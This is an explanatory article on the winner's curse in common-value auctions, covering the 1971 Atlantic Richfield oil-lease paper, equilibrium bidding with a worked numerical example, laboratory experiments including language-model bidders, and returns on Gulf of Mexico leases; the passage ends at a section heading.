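# The winner's curse: why auction winners overpay, and how it relates to Goodhart's law

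## The oil-lease paper and the theory of common-value auctions

The winner's curse is the tendency of auction winners to overpay, or to gain less than they expected, when nobody knows for certain what the item is worth. Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, named it in 1971 in *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations*, a paper about auctions of drilling rights. Economists have since worked out its theory, reproduced it in the laboratory and argued over whether it occurs in real markets. A similar bias arises without rival bidders whenever someone picks the option with the highest estimate. This bias connects the winner's curse to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it to select or reward.

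Companies can overpay for oil leases even when their geology is sound. Suppose several companies want to drill the same tract, which holds a fixed amount of oil and is worth about the same to each of them. Each company estimates the value independently. The estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average, but some are too high and some too low. Every company bids below its estimate to leave room for profit. John Kagel, an economist at Ohio State University, points out in AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'* that if all of them take off the same 30 percent, the company with the highest estimate still wins. The highest of several unbiased estimates is, on average, too high.

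A buyer with no competitors avoids this problem because its overestimates and underestimates of tract values roughly cancel out. A bidder with competitors tends to lose the tracts it undervalues to someone else. *How to Estimate Worth of Minor Value Oil, Gas Producing Properties*, in Oil & Gas Journal, quotes the 1971 paper's description of what the bidder ends up with as "a biased set" of properties.

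### Two lease sales at Atlantic Refining

Capen later told AAPG Explorer, the magazine of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists, how the work began. In the early 1960s his employer, then called Atlantic Refining, bought nearly everything it bid on at a Gulf of Mexico lease sale. The purchases strained its budget for a couple of years. Management asked the research department whether operations research, the mathematical study of decisions, could keep it from happening again.

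The job went to Campbell, who started from the work of Lawrence Friedman. Friedman (1956), in *A Competitive-Bidding Strategy*, had shown how to choose a sealed bid from rivals' past bidding patterns. For a contract that goes to the lowest bidder, as Sugrue (1977), in *The Design and Evaluation of Three Competitive Bidding Models*, sets it out, the bidder picks the bid b that maximizes

p(b) × (b − c),

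where p(b) is the probability of winning with b and c is the expected cost of doing the work. Friedman allowed for uncertainty about the cost, but his c is the same number whether the bidder wins or loses. AAPG Explorer mentions an error in Friedman's work without identifying it. Whatever that error was, the fixed c leaves out the winner's curse, since a contractor who underbids a dozen rivals has probably underestimated the cost.

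Friedman's approach did at least recommend bidding below one's own estimate, and Campbell cut the bids for the next Gulf sale by about 30 percent. But everyone else at Atlantic had drawn the same lesson from the last sale. The geologists had lowered their estimates of the chance of success, the geophysicists had shrunk the targets, and Capen suspects that the bookkeepers had raised the discount rate. Together, these changes lowered the bids so much that Atlantic bought nothing.

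The company had learned that it should bid less than it thought a tract was worth, but then found that it didn't know how much less. Campbell worked with Clapp, a graduate of MIT's business school, to correct Friedman's error and build a simulation of the bidding process that ran 20,000 random trials. Capen, a geophysicist who had gone back to university part-time to study statistics, took over Campbell's work in 1965 and was responsible for applying it to the company's offshore bids from 1967.

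### The 1971 model

In the model, a company chooses only its *bid level*, the fraction of its estimate that it bids. The analysts fix a true value for the tract and draw a random estimate for each company. Each company bids its estimate times its bid level, and the highest bid wins. Over many trials, the analysts calculate a given company's chance of winning and the average price it pays when it wins. They then try other bid levels for that company and keep the one with the highest expected profit, which is the chance of winning times the difference between the true value and the average winning bid.

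Sugrue gives the mathematics behind the simulation. Let g(x) be the probability density of the company's own bid, and Fᵢ(x) the probability that rival i bids less than x. The density of the company's *winning* bids is then

h(x) = k × F₁(x) × F₂(x) × … × Fₙ(x) × g(x),

where k is a constant that makes the total probability equal one. The product of the F terms is the probability of beating every rival with a bid of x. It is small for low bids and close to one for high bids, so winning bids come disproportionately from the top of the company's own range, which is where its estimates are too high. Each additional rival adds another factor to the product and tilts the distribution further.

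Capen, Clapp and Campbell chose the lognormal distribution for the spread of the estimates. In this distribution, the logarithm of the estimate follows a bell curve, so an estimate is as likely to be double the true value as half of it. Sugrue objected that they offered no empirical evidence for the choice. Capen answered years later that they had seen the pattern in the bids and that theory also supported it. Nordt (2009), in *A Study of Strategies for Oil and Gas Auctions*, describes papers from 1965 and 1970 in which bids on individual offshore tracts also followed the lognormal curve. The explanation proposed in 1965 was that an estimate of a tract's value is the product of many uncertain quantities.

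Nordt also notes that the 1971 model takes the true value to be the geometric mean of the estimates, which is slightly different from assuming that the estimates are unbiased. Half of the estimates lie above the true value and half below, but the high ones miss by more dollars, so the arithmetic mean is too high even before the auction selects a winner.

The resulting rule was that a company should bid about 30 percent of its estimate, adjusted for competition and uncertainty, a much deeper cut than Campbell's earlier hedge of taking about 30 percent off. The spread of bids helps explain such a low fraction. Nordt reports a study of federal offshore leases sold from 1954 to 1974 in which the natural logarithms of the bids on a tract had a standard deviation of about 1.0. If every company bids the same fraction of its estimate, the estimates are as widely scattered as the bids. The highest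 of four such estimates is then typically about 2.7 times the true value, and the highest of seven about 3.7 times. Just to break even in the typical case, the winner has to bid about 37 percent of its estimate against three rivals and 27 percent against six.

The paper's advice, in Nordt's summary, was that a company should lower its bid level when it has less information than its competitors, when the value is more uncertain, and when there are more than three competitors. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) put the hypothesis behind this advice into a formal model and found that it held much more generally than for the lognormal curve alone. Bidding a fixed fraction is harder to justify. Using an example based on a federal offshore sale, Engelbrecht-Wiggans showed in *Bidding in Auctions with Multiplicative Lognormal Errors* that when all companies follow such rules, the result can be far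 from an equilibrium, meaning that some could do better by bidding differently.

### Common values and private values

Economists call the sale of an oil lease a *common-value* auction because the lease is worth the same to every bidder, though none of them knows how much. Each bidder has only a *signal*, its own noisy estimate of that value. In a *private-value* auction, each bidder knows exactly what the item is worth to them, and that value differs from bidder to bidder. Many real auctions mix the two. Kagel (2003), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, gives the example of a painting, which a buyer may want both for the pleasure of looking at it (a private value) and for its resale price (a common value).

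With private values, each bidder knows what the item is worth to them and would learn nothing more about that by winning, so they only have to decide how to bid. In a *first-price* sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, so a lower bid means more profit from winning but a smaller chance of it. In a *second-price* auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. This removes the trade-off, and bidders can do no better than to bid exactly what the item is worth to them.

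Winning a common-value auction gives a bidder reason to lower their own estimate, because the losing bidders had lower signals and those signals are evidence about the same oil. The theorists Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber, whose 1982 paper gave the subject its general framework, called the relationship among the signals and the value *affiliation*. Roughly, a high signal for one bidder makes it more likely that the value is high and that the other signals are high as well.

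### A worked example

Let an item be worth v dollars to everyone. Each of n bidders receives a signal that is equally likely to fall anywhere between v − e and v + e, and all of them know e. The value v could lie anywhere in a wide range. This example excludes signals near the ends of that range, which carry extra information. Economists have used this design in many experiments.

On average, n random signals divide the interval from v − e to v + e into n + 1 equal gaps, each of length 2e/(n + 1). The highest signal sits one gap below the top. It therefore exceeds the true value, on average, by

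e − 2e/(n + 1) = e(n − 1)/(n + 1).

If e = $12, the highest signal is too high by $7.20 on average with four bidders and by $9.00 with seven. If every bidder uses the same *discount*, bidding $8 less than their signal, the winner makes an average of $0.80 against three rivals but loses an average of $1.00 against six. The bidders' accuracy and bidding rule are the same in both cases, so the loss comes from the additional rivals alone.

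Writers use the phrase "winner's curse" in at least three ways, two of which Thaler (1988) distinguishes in *The Winner's Curse*. In the stronger version, the winning bid exceeds the item's value and the winner loses money, as happens here with seven bidders. In the milder version, the item is worth less than the winner estimated, so the winner is disappointed but may still make a profit. With four bidders, for example, a bidder who took their own signal at face value expected to make $8 but made 80 cents.

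Kagel regrets that theorists also commonly use the term "winner's curse" for the difference between the naive expectation of the value and the expectation conditional on winning. In the example, that difference is $7.20 with four bidders and $9.00 with seven, whatever anyone bids. It is a property of the information, and it does not harm a bidder who fully allows for it. Thaler can therefore write that the curse cannot occur among rational bidders, and a theorist can say that rational bidders always face it, without contradiction, because they use the term differently. Thaler and Kagel reserve it for bidders who fail to allow fully for the difference.

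### Equilibrium bids

Bidders can avoid the winner's curse by *conditioning on winning*, which means estimating the value as if their own bid will be the highest. They cannot know in advance whether their signal is the highest, but they do not need to, because they pay nothing if they lose and so only need to plan for winning. EconPort, an economics teaching site, advises bidders to assume that their estimate is the highest and discount it accordingly.

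In the example, that means subtracting $7.20 from the signal when there are four bidders. But a bidder who subtracts only that much just breaks even. To find how much more to subtract, one looks for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no bidder could gain by changing only their own. The idea appeared in the bidding literature before the oil engineers published. Sugrue describes a 1969 paper in which Michael Rothkopf asked what would happen if every bidder, not just one, bid to maximize expected profit.

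For risk-neutral bidders in a first-price auction with uniform signals, the equilibrium bid is x − e, where x is the bidder's signal and e is the largest possible error in that signal. If e is $12, everyone bids $12 below their signal. The winner's average profit is then $12 minus their average overestimate. With n bidders, this profit is 2e/(n + 1), or $4.80 when there are four.

No bidder gains by deviating from the rule. A bidder who follows it against three others wins a quarter of the time and earns an average of $1.20 per auction. If this bidder alone cuts the discount to $8, they win about 42 percent of the time, but the extra wins come mostly when their signal is too high, so average profit falls to $2.07 per win and 86 cents per auction. Raising the discount to $14 increases average profit per win to $6.40 but lowers the chance of winning to 18 percent, so the bidder earns only $1.13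 per auction.

No signal is more than $12 too high, so a bid of x − $12 can never exceed the true value. Kagel notes that a bidder who follows this rule cannot lose money in any single auction.

In a second-price auction the winner pays the runner-up's bid, so bidders can bid more. Each should bid the amount at which they would just break even if the strongest rival had the same signal. Two tied signals at the top count as one, so the expected overestimate is that of the highest of n − 1 signals. The equilibrium bid is therefore x − e(n − 2)/n. With four bidders the discount is $6.00. A winner can lose money in a particular auction if the two highest signals are both much too high, but winners don't lose money on average.

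| Bidders | Highest signal exceeds value by | Winner's profit if all discount by $8 | First-price equilibrium: discount | First-price equilibrium: profit | Second-price equilibrium: discount | Second-price equilibrium: profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4.00 | $4.00 | $12.00 | $8.00 | $0.00 | $4.00 |
| 4 | $7.20 | $0.80 | $12.00 | $4.80 | $6.00 | $3.60 |
| 7 | $9.00 | −$1.00 | $12.00 | $3.00 | $8.57 | $2.57 |
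| 51 | $11.54 | −$3.54 | $12.00 | $0.46 | $11.53 | $0.45 |

*Average amounts per auction won, with e = $12.*

The winner earns less in the second-price auction than in the first-price auction, and the seller earns correspondingly more. In the second-price auction, the runner-up's signal sets the price, rather than the winner's. Because the runner-up's signal is separate evidence about the item's value, a winner with a given signal tends to pay more when the item is worth more, and so profits less from private information. Milgrom and Weber proved more generally that when signals are affiliated, the second-price auction brings the seller at least as much on average as the first-price auction.

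### More rivals

With private values, a bidder should respond to extra competition by bidding higher. If the values are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, the equilibrium bid in a first-price auction with n bidders is (n − 1)/n of one's own value, which is 75 percent with four bidders and 86 percent with seven.

Thaler explains that adding rivals in a common-value auction has two opposing effects on how much to bid. More rivals make it harder to win, which is a reason to bid more, but they also make it more likely that the winner has overestimated, which is a reason to bid less. In the first-price example, the $12 discount consists of a correction for overestimating and a margin of profit. Going from four bidders to seven raises the correction from $7.20 to $9.00 and reduces the margin from $4.80 to $3.00, so the total stays at $12.

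That exact cancellation is special to uniform signals away from the ends of the value range. Near the lower end, equilibrium bids are slightly above x − e, by an amount that shrinks as bidders are added, so bids under the complete formula are somewhat lower in larger groups. The best bids in the lognormal model of 1971 were also lower once there were more than three competitors, and Kagel gives oil companies much the same advice. Neither model supports the natural response to more competitors, which is to bid higher. Thaler quotes the 1971 paper's view that a company should feel "ill" if it has won a tract against 50 others.

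Competition reduces careful bidders' profits, but in equilibrium it does not make them lose money on average, because any of them could stay away and earn nothing. Thaler cites a 1984 paper by James Cox and Mark Isaac for the point that the curse cannot occur if all bidders are rational. Robert Wilson showed in 1977 that, under certain conditions on the signals, the winning bid in a common-value auction approaches the true value as the number of bidders grows, although none of them knows that value. In the example, the winner's average profit falls to 46 cents with 51 bidders.

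### A careful bidder among careless ones

These results assume that everyone bids correctly. To do so, bidders have to know how noisy the signals are, know how many rivals they face, and trust those rivals to reason as they do. Thaler remarks that finding the optimal bid is not trivial, and that whether real bidders find it is an empirical question.

Suppose six bidders in the example stick to a discount of $8 and a seventh understands the problem. The seventh bidder's best reply is still a discount of $12. That bidder earns $2.50 per win but wins only about 4 percent of the auctions, which averages about 10 cents per auction. If the other six also used a $12 discount, each of the seven would earn about 43 cents per auction.

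Atlantic's analysts were in roughly this position. Capen recalled that many managers disliked the strategy because it reduced their chance of winning, and that they would rather buy leases than maximize profit. The company might not learn the results of a sale for five to ten years, by which time the people responsible had moved on. It still used the method for more than 30 years, and Capen credited the method with saving about $300 million at one sale.

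The company's lawyers and some of its managers were reluctant to share the method. The researchers wanted to tell the whole industry, because if everyone lowered their bids, all the oil companies would be better off at the expense of the sellers. Their vice president called the idea "legalized collusion." Capen spoke about the curse at an industry meeting in 1970, where he had an audience of 600 guess his weight to show how estimates scatter, and the paper appeared a year later. Kagel notes that many economists doubted that oil companies would make the same mistake year after year. A simpler explanation for the complaint about overbidding was that a company can expect lower bids from its rivals at the next sale if it persuades them they have been bidding too much.

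## Laboratory experiments

In a real auction, outsiders rarely see the bidders' estimates, and the item's true value may stay unclear for years. This makes it hard to tell a bidder who reasoned badly from one who was unlucky. An experimenter knows the value from the start and can compare every bid with the information the bidder had.

### Jars of coins

*I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson, 1983) reports the first experiment to demonstrate the winner's curse, run with 419 MBA students in 12 classes at Boston University. Each class bid in four first-price auctions. The four lots were 800 pennies, 160 nickels, 200 large paper clips that counted as four cents each, and 400 small ones that counted as two cents each. Each lot was worth $8, but the students did not know this. The winner of each auction paid their bid and received the lot's value in cash. Students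 also wrote down their best estimate of the value and a range they were 90 percent sure contained it, and the closest estimate in each auction earned $2. Students learned the results only after all four auctions were over.

Each student bid as a member of a group of a stated size, between 4 and 26. The researchers averaged the winning bid over every group of that size that the class could have formed, instead of actually splitting the class into groups. In a class of 40 with a group size of 10, for example, the highest bidder has a one in four chance of being in a randomly chosen group, and wins whenever they are. The second-highest bidder wins if they are in the group and the highest bidder is not, and so on for lower bids. Weighting each bid by its chance of winning gives an average that does not depend on a single random grouping.

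The students tended to guess low, with a mean estimate of $5.13, which should have protected them from overpaying. But the winning bid averaged $10.01, for an average loss of $2.01. The average winning bid was above $8 in 26 of the 48 auctions, and above $9 in 23 of those. Most students bid cautiously. The researchers' fitted equation implies that a student with an average estimate bid less than $4.

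Students bid about 53 cents more for each extra dollar in their estimate, so high bids tended to come from people with high estimates. Students who were less sure of the value lowered their bids only slightly, by three cents for each extra dollar in their range. The number of rivals had no detectable effect on individual bids. But a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very high bid, and each additional bidder raised the average winning bid by about 18 cents.

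The size of the average loss is less reliable than the fact that losses were common. Bazerman and Samuelson acknowledge that a few grossly inflated bids strongly affected the averages. Their method of averaging does not fix this, because a student who bid $40 would win the auction in every possible group that included them. Kagel adds that the students had no practice and no feedback between auctions. Many economists would expect people who bid like this to learn from their losses or run out of money.

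### Repetition and feedback

Kagel and his colleague Dan Levin designed experiments that gave bidders the chance to do both. They used the uniform signals of the worked example above, in which every signal lies within a known distance e of the true value. Bidders started with a cash balance that rose and fell with their profits and losses, and they had to stop if it fell below zero. After each auction, everyone saw all the bids, the signal behind each bid, the true value and the winner's profit. The experimenters also told each bidder the lowest value consistent with their signal, and a bid of that amount can never lose money.

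Kagel's 2003 survey of these experiments gives the following averages.

| Bidders | Actual profit per auction | Equilibrium profit per auction | Share of highest bids above the item's expected value* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced, first nine auctions | −$2.57 | $1.90 | 82% |
| Experienced, groups of 3–4 | $4.32 | $7.48 | 19% |
| Experienced, groups of 6–7 | −$0.54 | $4.82 | 54% |

*\*Expected value for a bidder who holds the highest signal.*

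The inexperienced bidders had two or three practice rounds, but winners still made a profit in only 17 percent of the auctions, and about 41 percent of the participants eventually went bankrupt. Of all bids, including losing ones, 59 percent were higher than the item's expected value to a bidder with the highest signal, so a few reckless people cannot account for these results.

The experienced bidders, who had taken part in at least one earlier session, made money in small groups, though only 58 percent of what equilibrium bidding would have earned. The same people lost money in larger groups. Equilibrium profits were also lower in the larger groups, by $2.66, but actual profits fell by $4.86. The bidders had raised their bids in response to the extra rivals, although equilibrium bids would have been no higher. Kagel concludes that they had learned how much to bid in a small group without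 learning a principle they could apply to a larger one.

Second-price auctions provide a cleaner test of whether bidders adjust to the number of rivals, because the equilibrium bid clearly falls as rivals are added. Participants did not change their bids when they faced more rivals. According to Thaler, small groups earned about 53 percent of the equilibrium profit, and large groups lost $2.15 per auction, compared with an equilibrium profit of $3.95.

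Bidders who had taken part in at least two earlier sessions largely stopped losing money, but they still earned much less than the equilibrium profit and bid far more aggressively than was best against their actual rivals. Kagel cautions that learning may be slower outside the laboratory, where feedback is much poorer.

### Limited liability

Robert Hansen and John Lott argued in 1991 that overbidding in these experiments might be rational. A participant with $5 left who overpays by $20 loses only $5 because the experimenter absorbs the other $15, so a high bid could be a sensible gamble.

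Kagel and Levin replied that the balances were almost always too large for the gamble to be profitable. They simulated auctions with four or seven bidders and signals that could be off by up to $30. Kagel reports that a balance of $4.50 was enough to make departing from the equilibrium unprofitable in a single auction, and that 48 of their 50 bidders always had at least that much. If the objection were right, bidders would also overbid more in small groups, where a higher bid does more to improve the chance of winning, but in the experiments they overbid more in large groups.

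Barry Lind and Charles Plott changed the design so that participants had more to lose. Alongside the common-value auctions, they ran private-value ones that gave participants a steady income to set against their losses. They also ran auctions in which participants sold items of unknown value instead of buying them. Their results largely matched Kagel and Levin's.

James Cox, Sam Dinkin and Vernon Smith reset each bidder's balance before every auction to an amount too large to exhaust. Across all their data, the resets made no significant difference to bids. In a narrower analysis of experienced participants, the resets raised bids, whereas Hansen and Lott had predicted they would lower them. Kagel suggests that bidders whose balances carry over may be careful because bankruptcy would shut them out of later, profitable auctions. He also suggests that participants may have taken the reset auctions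 less seriously because the experimenters paid out on only a few of them.

### When more information lowers the price

Auction theory predicts that a seller gains, on average, by publishing evidence about the item's value. Kagel and Levin tested this by announcing the lowest of the bidders' signals.

The worked example with four bidders and e = $12 shows why this should raise the price. A bidder with a signal of $100 assumes this signal is the highest and estimates the value at $92.80. If it is the highest, the lowest signal will be $85.60 on average. The best estimate is then halfway between the two signals, which is still $92.80, so the announcement gives this bidder no reason to change their estimate.

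But if the $100 signal is only the second highest, the lowest signal will be $90.40 on average. The bidder, who still plans for the case in which their own signal is the highest, raises their estimate to $95.20. Bidders below the top therefore tend to bid more after the announcement, and the top bidder has to bid more to stay ahead of them.

A cursed top bidder, by contrast, has taken the $100 signal at face value. Learning that someone else's signal was only $85.60 lowers their estimate, to $92.80 if they use the news correctly. When the top bidders overestimate badly enough, these reductions outweigh the other bidders' increases, and the seller receives less.

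Kagel and Levin observed both effects. In groups of three or four, where the curse was mild, the announcement raised the seller's revenue, but by only 38 percent of the predicted amount. In groups of six or seven, it lowered revenue by $1.79 per auction, whereas in equilibrium it would have raised revenue by $1.78. Kagel stresses that the bidders' mistake therefore reverses the theory's advice to the seller, in addition to raising prices.

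An English auction, in which the price rises openly, also gives bidders information, because they can see when their rivals drop out. Kagel describes an experiment in which winners lost an average of $3.75 in sealed-bid auctions and $1.80 in English auctions, with groups of seven inexperienced bidders and e = $12. The English auctions therefore brought the seller $1.95 less, although in equilibrium they would have brought in $1.08 more. With groups of four very experienced bidders and e = $18, the English auctions brought in $2.21 more than the sealed-bid auctions.

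### Construction executives

Students might make mistakes that professionals would avoid. In *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions*, Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989) tested this with executives from local construction companies who averaged more than 20 years in the industry. The auctions worked like bidding for a building contract, to suit the executives' experience. The lowest bidder won the right to supply an item whose cost nobody knew, and each bidder had a noisy estimate of that cost.

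With four bidders, the executives lost an average of $1.01 per auction and the students lost $0.37, a difference that was not statistically significant. Equilibrium bidding would have earned each group more than $5. The comparison used a single session with five executives, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups. Still, the executives' long experience of bidding did not bring them anywhere near the equilibrium.

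Two experienced students later joined the executives to make a group of seven. The executives then raised their bids slightly, which is the right direction when the lowest bid wins, but not by enough. With e = $12, their average loss grew from $0.57 to $1.98. Announcing the highest cost estimate should have lowered the winning price by $1.60, but it raised the price by $2.91 over 11 auctions.

Dyer and colleagues argue that the executives were trying, since their bids followed their cost estimates closely and good bidding could have earned someone nearly $100 in three hours. One question after the instructions was "What is my overhead at this time?" In construction, costs such as overhead differ between firms, so a low bid may reflect a real advantage rather than an error. Dyer and colleagues believe that the executives had learned rules of thumb that worked in their own business but not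 in the laboratory. A later paper, *Bidding in Common Value Auctions*, adds that the industry has ways for contractors to escape the curse even after they bid too low.

### Acquire a company

The same mistake can occur with only one bidder. In a problem that Samuelson and Bazerman published in 1985, a buyer makes a single offer for a company. The company is worth between $0 and $100 per share to its owner, with every value equally likely. Whatever it is worth to the owner, it is worth 50 percent more to the buyer. The owner, who alone knows the value, accepts any offer that equals or exceeds what the company is worth to them.

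Thaler describes the usual line of thought. The company is worth $50 on average to its owner and therefore $75 to the buyer, so an offer somewhere in between should benefit both. But suppose the buyer offers $60. The owner accepts only if the company is worth $60 or less to them, which means $30 on average. It is then worth $45 on average to the buyer, who has paid $60. The same reasoning applies to any offer b up to $100. A company whose owner accepts it is worth an average of

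1.5 × b/2 = 0.75b

to the buyer, who loses a quarter of the price on average. The best offer is zero, even though the company is always worth more to the buyer than to the owner.

More than 90 percent of participants made a positive offer, and most offered between $50 and $75. Paying them according to their results lowered the offers only somewhat. In a follow-up study that Thaler describes, 69 MBA students at Northwestern University played 20 rounds for money and saw the outcome of each. Only five learned to offer a dollar or less, which took them about eight rounds on average. The others showed no sign of learning, and the average offer rose slightly towards the end. Learning is difficult partly because about a third of accepted offers make a profit, which makes the feedback misleading.

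### Repeating the experiments

Thaler and the economist Alex Imas revisited this research in a 2025 edition of *The Winner's Curse*, a book that covers many findings in behavioral economics besides the one in its title. They reran the book's central laboratory experiments on Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, and report that the results held up. Imas also had students repeat classic experiments in class for nearly a decade and saw none fail. These replications are good evidence that the behavior is not limited to the original participants, but they do not explain why people behave this way.

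Researchers have also used language models in place of human bidders. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including older ones such as GPT-4o. All five showed a stronger winner's curse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, as people do. Even GPT-5-mini showed this pattern, although it reasons at length before answering and bid almost perfectly in private-value auctions.

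These results are weak evidence about the causes of the human error, since the models were trained on human writing and may be imitating it. The models' errors also differ from people's. In second-price private-value auctions, people tend to bid more than the item is worth to them, while most of the models that made errors bid less.

### Why bidders overpay

Kagel credits an experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman with ruling out the enjoyment of winning as the cause of the curse. Auctions are hard in general, but common values make them harder. Shah and colleagues reconstructed human bids from published summaries of earlier experiments. In first-price auctions, the bids differed from the equilibrium by an average of about 48 percent with common values and 25 percent with private values. These figures are approximate because the experiments had different designs.

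Yet bidders do not ignore the problem completely. Lind and Plott noticed that actual bids, though too high, were closer to the equilibrium than to the bids of someone who treats their own signal as the item's value. In 2005, Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed an explanation they called *cursed equilibrium*. In their model, bidders correctly predict how often rivals will make each bid but underestimate, to varying degrees, how much those bids depend on what the rivals know. In the worked example with four bidders, a fully rational bidder subtracts $7.20 from their signal to estimate the value if they win, a half-cursed bidder subtracts $3.60, and a fully cursed bidder subtracts nothing. Such partial adjustment can cause losses in large groups and reduce profits in small ones.

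The model does less well on the company problem. A fully cursed buyer understands that an offer of b succeeds with probability b/100 but thinks the company is worth $75 on average whether or not the owner accepts. This buyer maximizes

(b/100) × (75 − b)

and offers $37.50, which is less than most participants offer.

Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, tested whether the mistake depends on other people. They replaced the owner with 100 cards face down on a computer screen, with values from 0 to 99. Participants chose a bid and then a card. If the bid was at least as high as the card's value, they paid the bid and received 1.5 times the value; otherwise nothing happened. There was no seller or rival whose thinking they could misjudge, yet average bids ranged from 29 to 39 across versions, and at most 40 percent of bids were zero.

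Perhaps people bid above zero because bidding zero was boring. To test this, Charness and Levin also used cards worth 20 to 119, for which the best bid, 40, earns a profit on average. More than 80 percent of bids were still above 40.

They also tried a much simpler version in which half the cards were worth 0 and half were worth 99. The only sensible bids are 0, which is safe, and 99, which has an equal chance of winning 49.5 or losing 99. Most participants saw that bids in between made no sense, but only 30 to 59 percent of all bids were zero. Cursed equilibrium cannot explain the nonzero bids, because even a fully cursed bidder would bid zero here. Neither can *level-k* models, in which each bidder assumes that everyone else reasons one step less deeply.

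Charness and Levin conclude that people have trouble seeing that a future event, such as the success of their bid, is relevant to the decision they face now. Eyster and Rabin suggest a similar, looser reading of their own theory, in which people understand that higher offers succeed more often but do not think through why. Kagel describes an experiment that also suggests the inference is difficult even when the danger is plain. One bidder knew the item's exact value, and the others knew that such a bidder was present. Inexperienced bidders were not significantly more cautious than in ordinary auctions.

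If the difficulty is working out what a successful bid implies, people should do better when this is worked out for them. Charness and Levin gave 86 other people the two-value problem as a choice among gambles, with the possible gains and losses written out. About 80 percent chose the gamble that corresponds to the best bid. The rest may have liked the risk, especially since they were playing with an extra $10 from the experimenters.

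## Evidence from oil leases and other real auctions

Capen, Clapp and Campbell built their case on the oil industry's record in the Gulf of Mexico. They wrote in 1971 that most analysts had found that companies were earning less there than they had intended. Excluding the years before 1950, when land was much cheaper, the Gulf had paid "something less than the local credit union."

Bids for the same oil lease often differed widely. Thaler reports that the highest serious bid was commonly 5 to 10 times the lowest. At the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million, while the second-highest bids totaled only $370 million. The winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up on 77 percent of the tracts, and at least four times as much on 26 percent.

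Even careful bidders would produce these gaps, which look like expensive mistakes. Suppose four companies' estimates are as scattered as the offshore bids that Nordt describes, and each company bids the same fraction of its estimate. The winner then typically bids roughly twice as much as the runner-up, whether the fraction is 90 percent or 30 percent, because cutting every bid in proportion leaves the ratios unchanged. The ratio therefore depends on how much the estimates differ, and is weak evidence of whether the bidders allowed for those differences.

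The same objection applies to newer figures. In *Winner's curse*, an Oil & Gas Journal article, Michael Walls of the Colorado School of Mines looked at deep-water Gulf lease sales from 2000 to 2018. On tracts with more than one bidder, winning bids since 2010 averaged more than double the second-highest bid. Walls calls the difference an "overbid," but a company can bid far more than the runner-up and still pay less than the tract is worth.

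### Returns on the Gulf leases

Profits are better evidence of overbidding than bids are. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen (1983), in *The Rate of Return Earned by Lessees under Cash Bonus Bidding*, studied 1,223 federal leases in the Gulf from 1954 to 1969. According to Thaler, they found an average loss of $192,128 per lease after discounting income and costs to the date of sale at 12.5 percent a year. About 62 percent of the leases were dry, and another 16 percent produced something but lost money. A few large finds can pay for many dry holes, so these percentages alone are not evidence of overbidding.

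The average loss is more informative, but it depends heavily on the discount rate. *Competition and Performance in OCS Oil and Gas Lease Sales* (Mead, Sorensen and colleagues, 1980), an earlier report on the same leases, gives totals that readers can use to calculate the companies' pre-tax profit at several rates.

| Discount rate | Value of leases after exploration and production costs | Payments to the government | Companies' average profit per lease |
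|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $10.70 billion | $5.64 billion | $4.13 million |
| 10% | $5.81 billion | $4.44 billion | $1.12 million |
| 15% | $2.81 billion | $3.67 billion | −$0.70 million |
| 20% | $1.33 billion | $3.25 billion | −$1.57 million |

The report puts the overall return at 11.43 percent a year before tax, compared with 19.81 percent for US manufacturing companies over roughly the same period. Yet in *Competition in Outer Shelf Oil and Gas Lease Auctions* (1986), Mead and his coauthors described their 1983 results as showing competitive returns. They had blamed "excessive enthusiasm" about the amount of oil only for the poor results of the first five sales, from 1954 to 1959.

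Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987), in *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*, found an average profit of $1.63 million per lease, in 1972 dollars, on nearly the same set of leases. They assumed that bidders expected oil prices to keep pace with inflation, as prices roughly had since 1950. This lowered their profit estimate, because oil rose from $3 to $35 a barrel between 1970 and 1981. But they also used a lower discount rate, 5 percent above inflation, and left out some costs, such as exploration before the sale, which both raised the estimate.

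The winners profited overall, but their results differed greatly between tracts. On *wildcat* tracts, which lie in areas where nobody has drilled, profits tended to fall as the number of bidders rose. Where seven or more companies bid, the winners lost money on average, even though these tracts were valuable.

Bidders who ignored the winner's curse would produce this pattern, but Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau thought another explanation at least as plausible. A company does not know how many rivals have studied a tract closely, so it can only correct for the number it expects. It will therefore correct too little on tracts that attract unusually many rivals and too much on tracts that attract few. In the worked example, bidders who all discount by $8 make a profit in groups of four and a loss in groups of seven. If they cannot tell which group they are in, they have to use the same discount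 in both, so a loss in the larger group does not show that the discount was too small overall.

### Scaling the bids

Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau also tested whether each company had bid too much. They multiplied all of one company's bids by the same factor and left its rivals' bids unchanged. For each factor from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.05, they calculated which tracts the company would have won and what profit it would have made. A company already bidding about the right amount should do best with a factor near 1.

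The best factor was below 1 for 12 of the 18 companies and groups of companies. Thaler gives the median as 0.68, but the factors in the published table have a median of 0.80.

Standard Oil of California shows how large the effect could be. It made $196 million on the 125 tracts it won, and would have made $358 million if it had bid only 30 percent as much on every tract. Its results also show the "biased set" that the 1971 paper described. The company averaged $1.57 million per tract on the tracts it won, but would have averaged $5.76 million if it had won all 398 tracts it bid on at the prices it offered.

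Texaco's best factor was 0.15, but the winner's curse was not its only problem. It would have lost an average of $1.18 million per tract even if it had won every tract it bid on, so its bids were too high even before competition selected the worst of them.

The test relies on hindsight, because no company knew its rivals' bids or how much oil it would find when it bid. In a few cases, one or two tracts noticeably changed the best factor. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau suspect that bad luck explains why Forest Oil lost money even though its best factor was 1.10. The 18 results are also not independent. The companies often bid on the same tracts, so if an area held less oil than anyone could reasonably have expected, the best factor would fall for many of them at once.

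### Tests of whether bidders allowed for the curse

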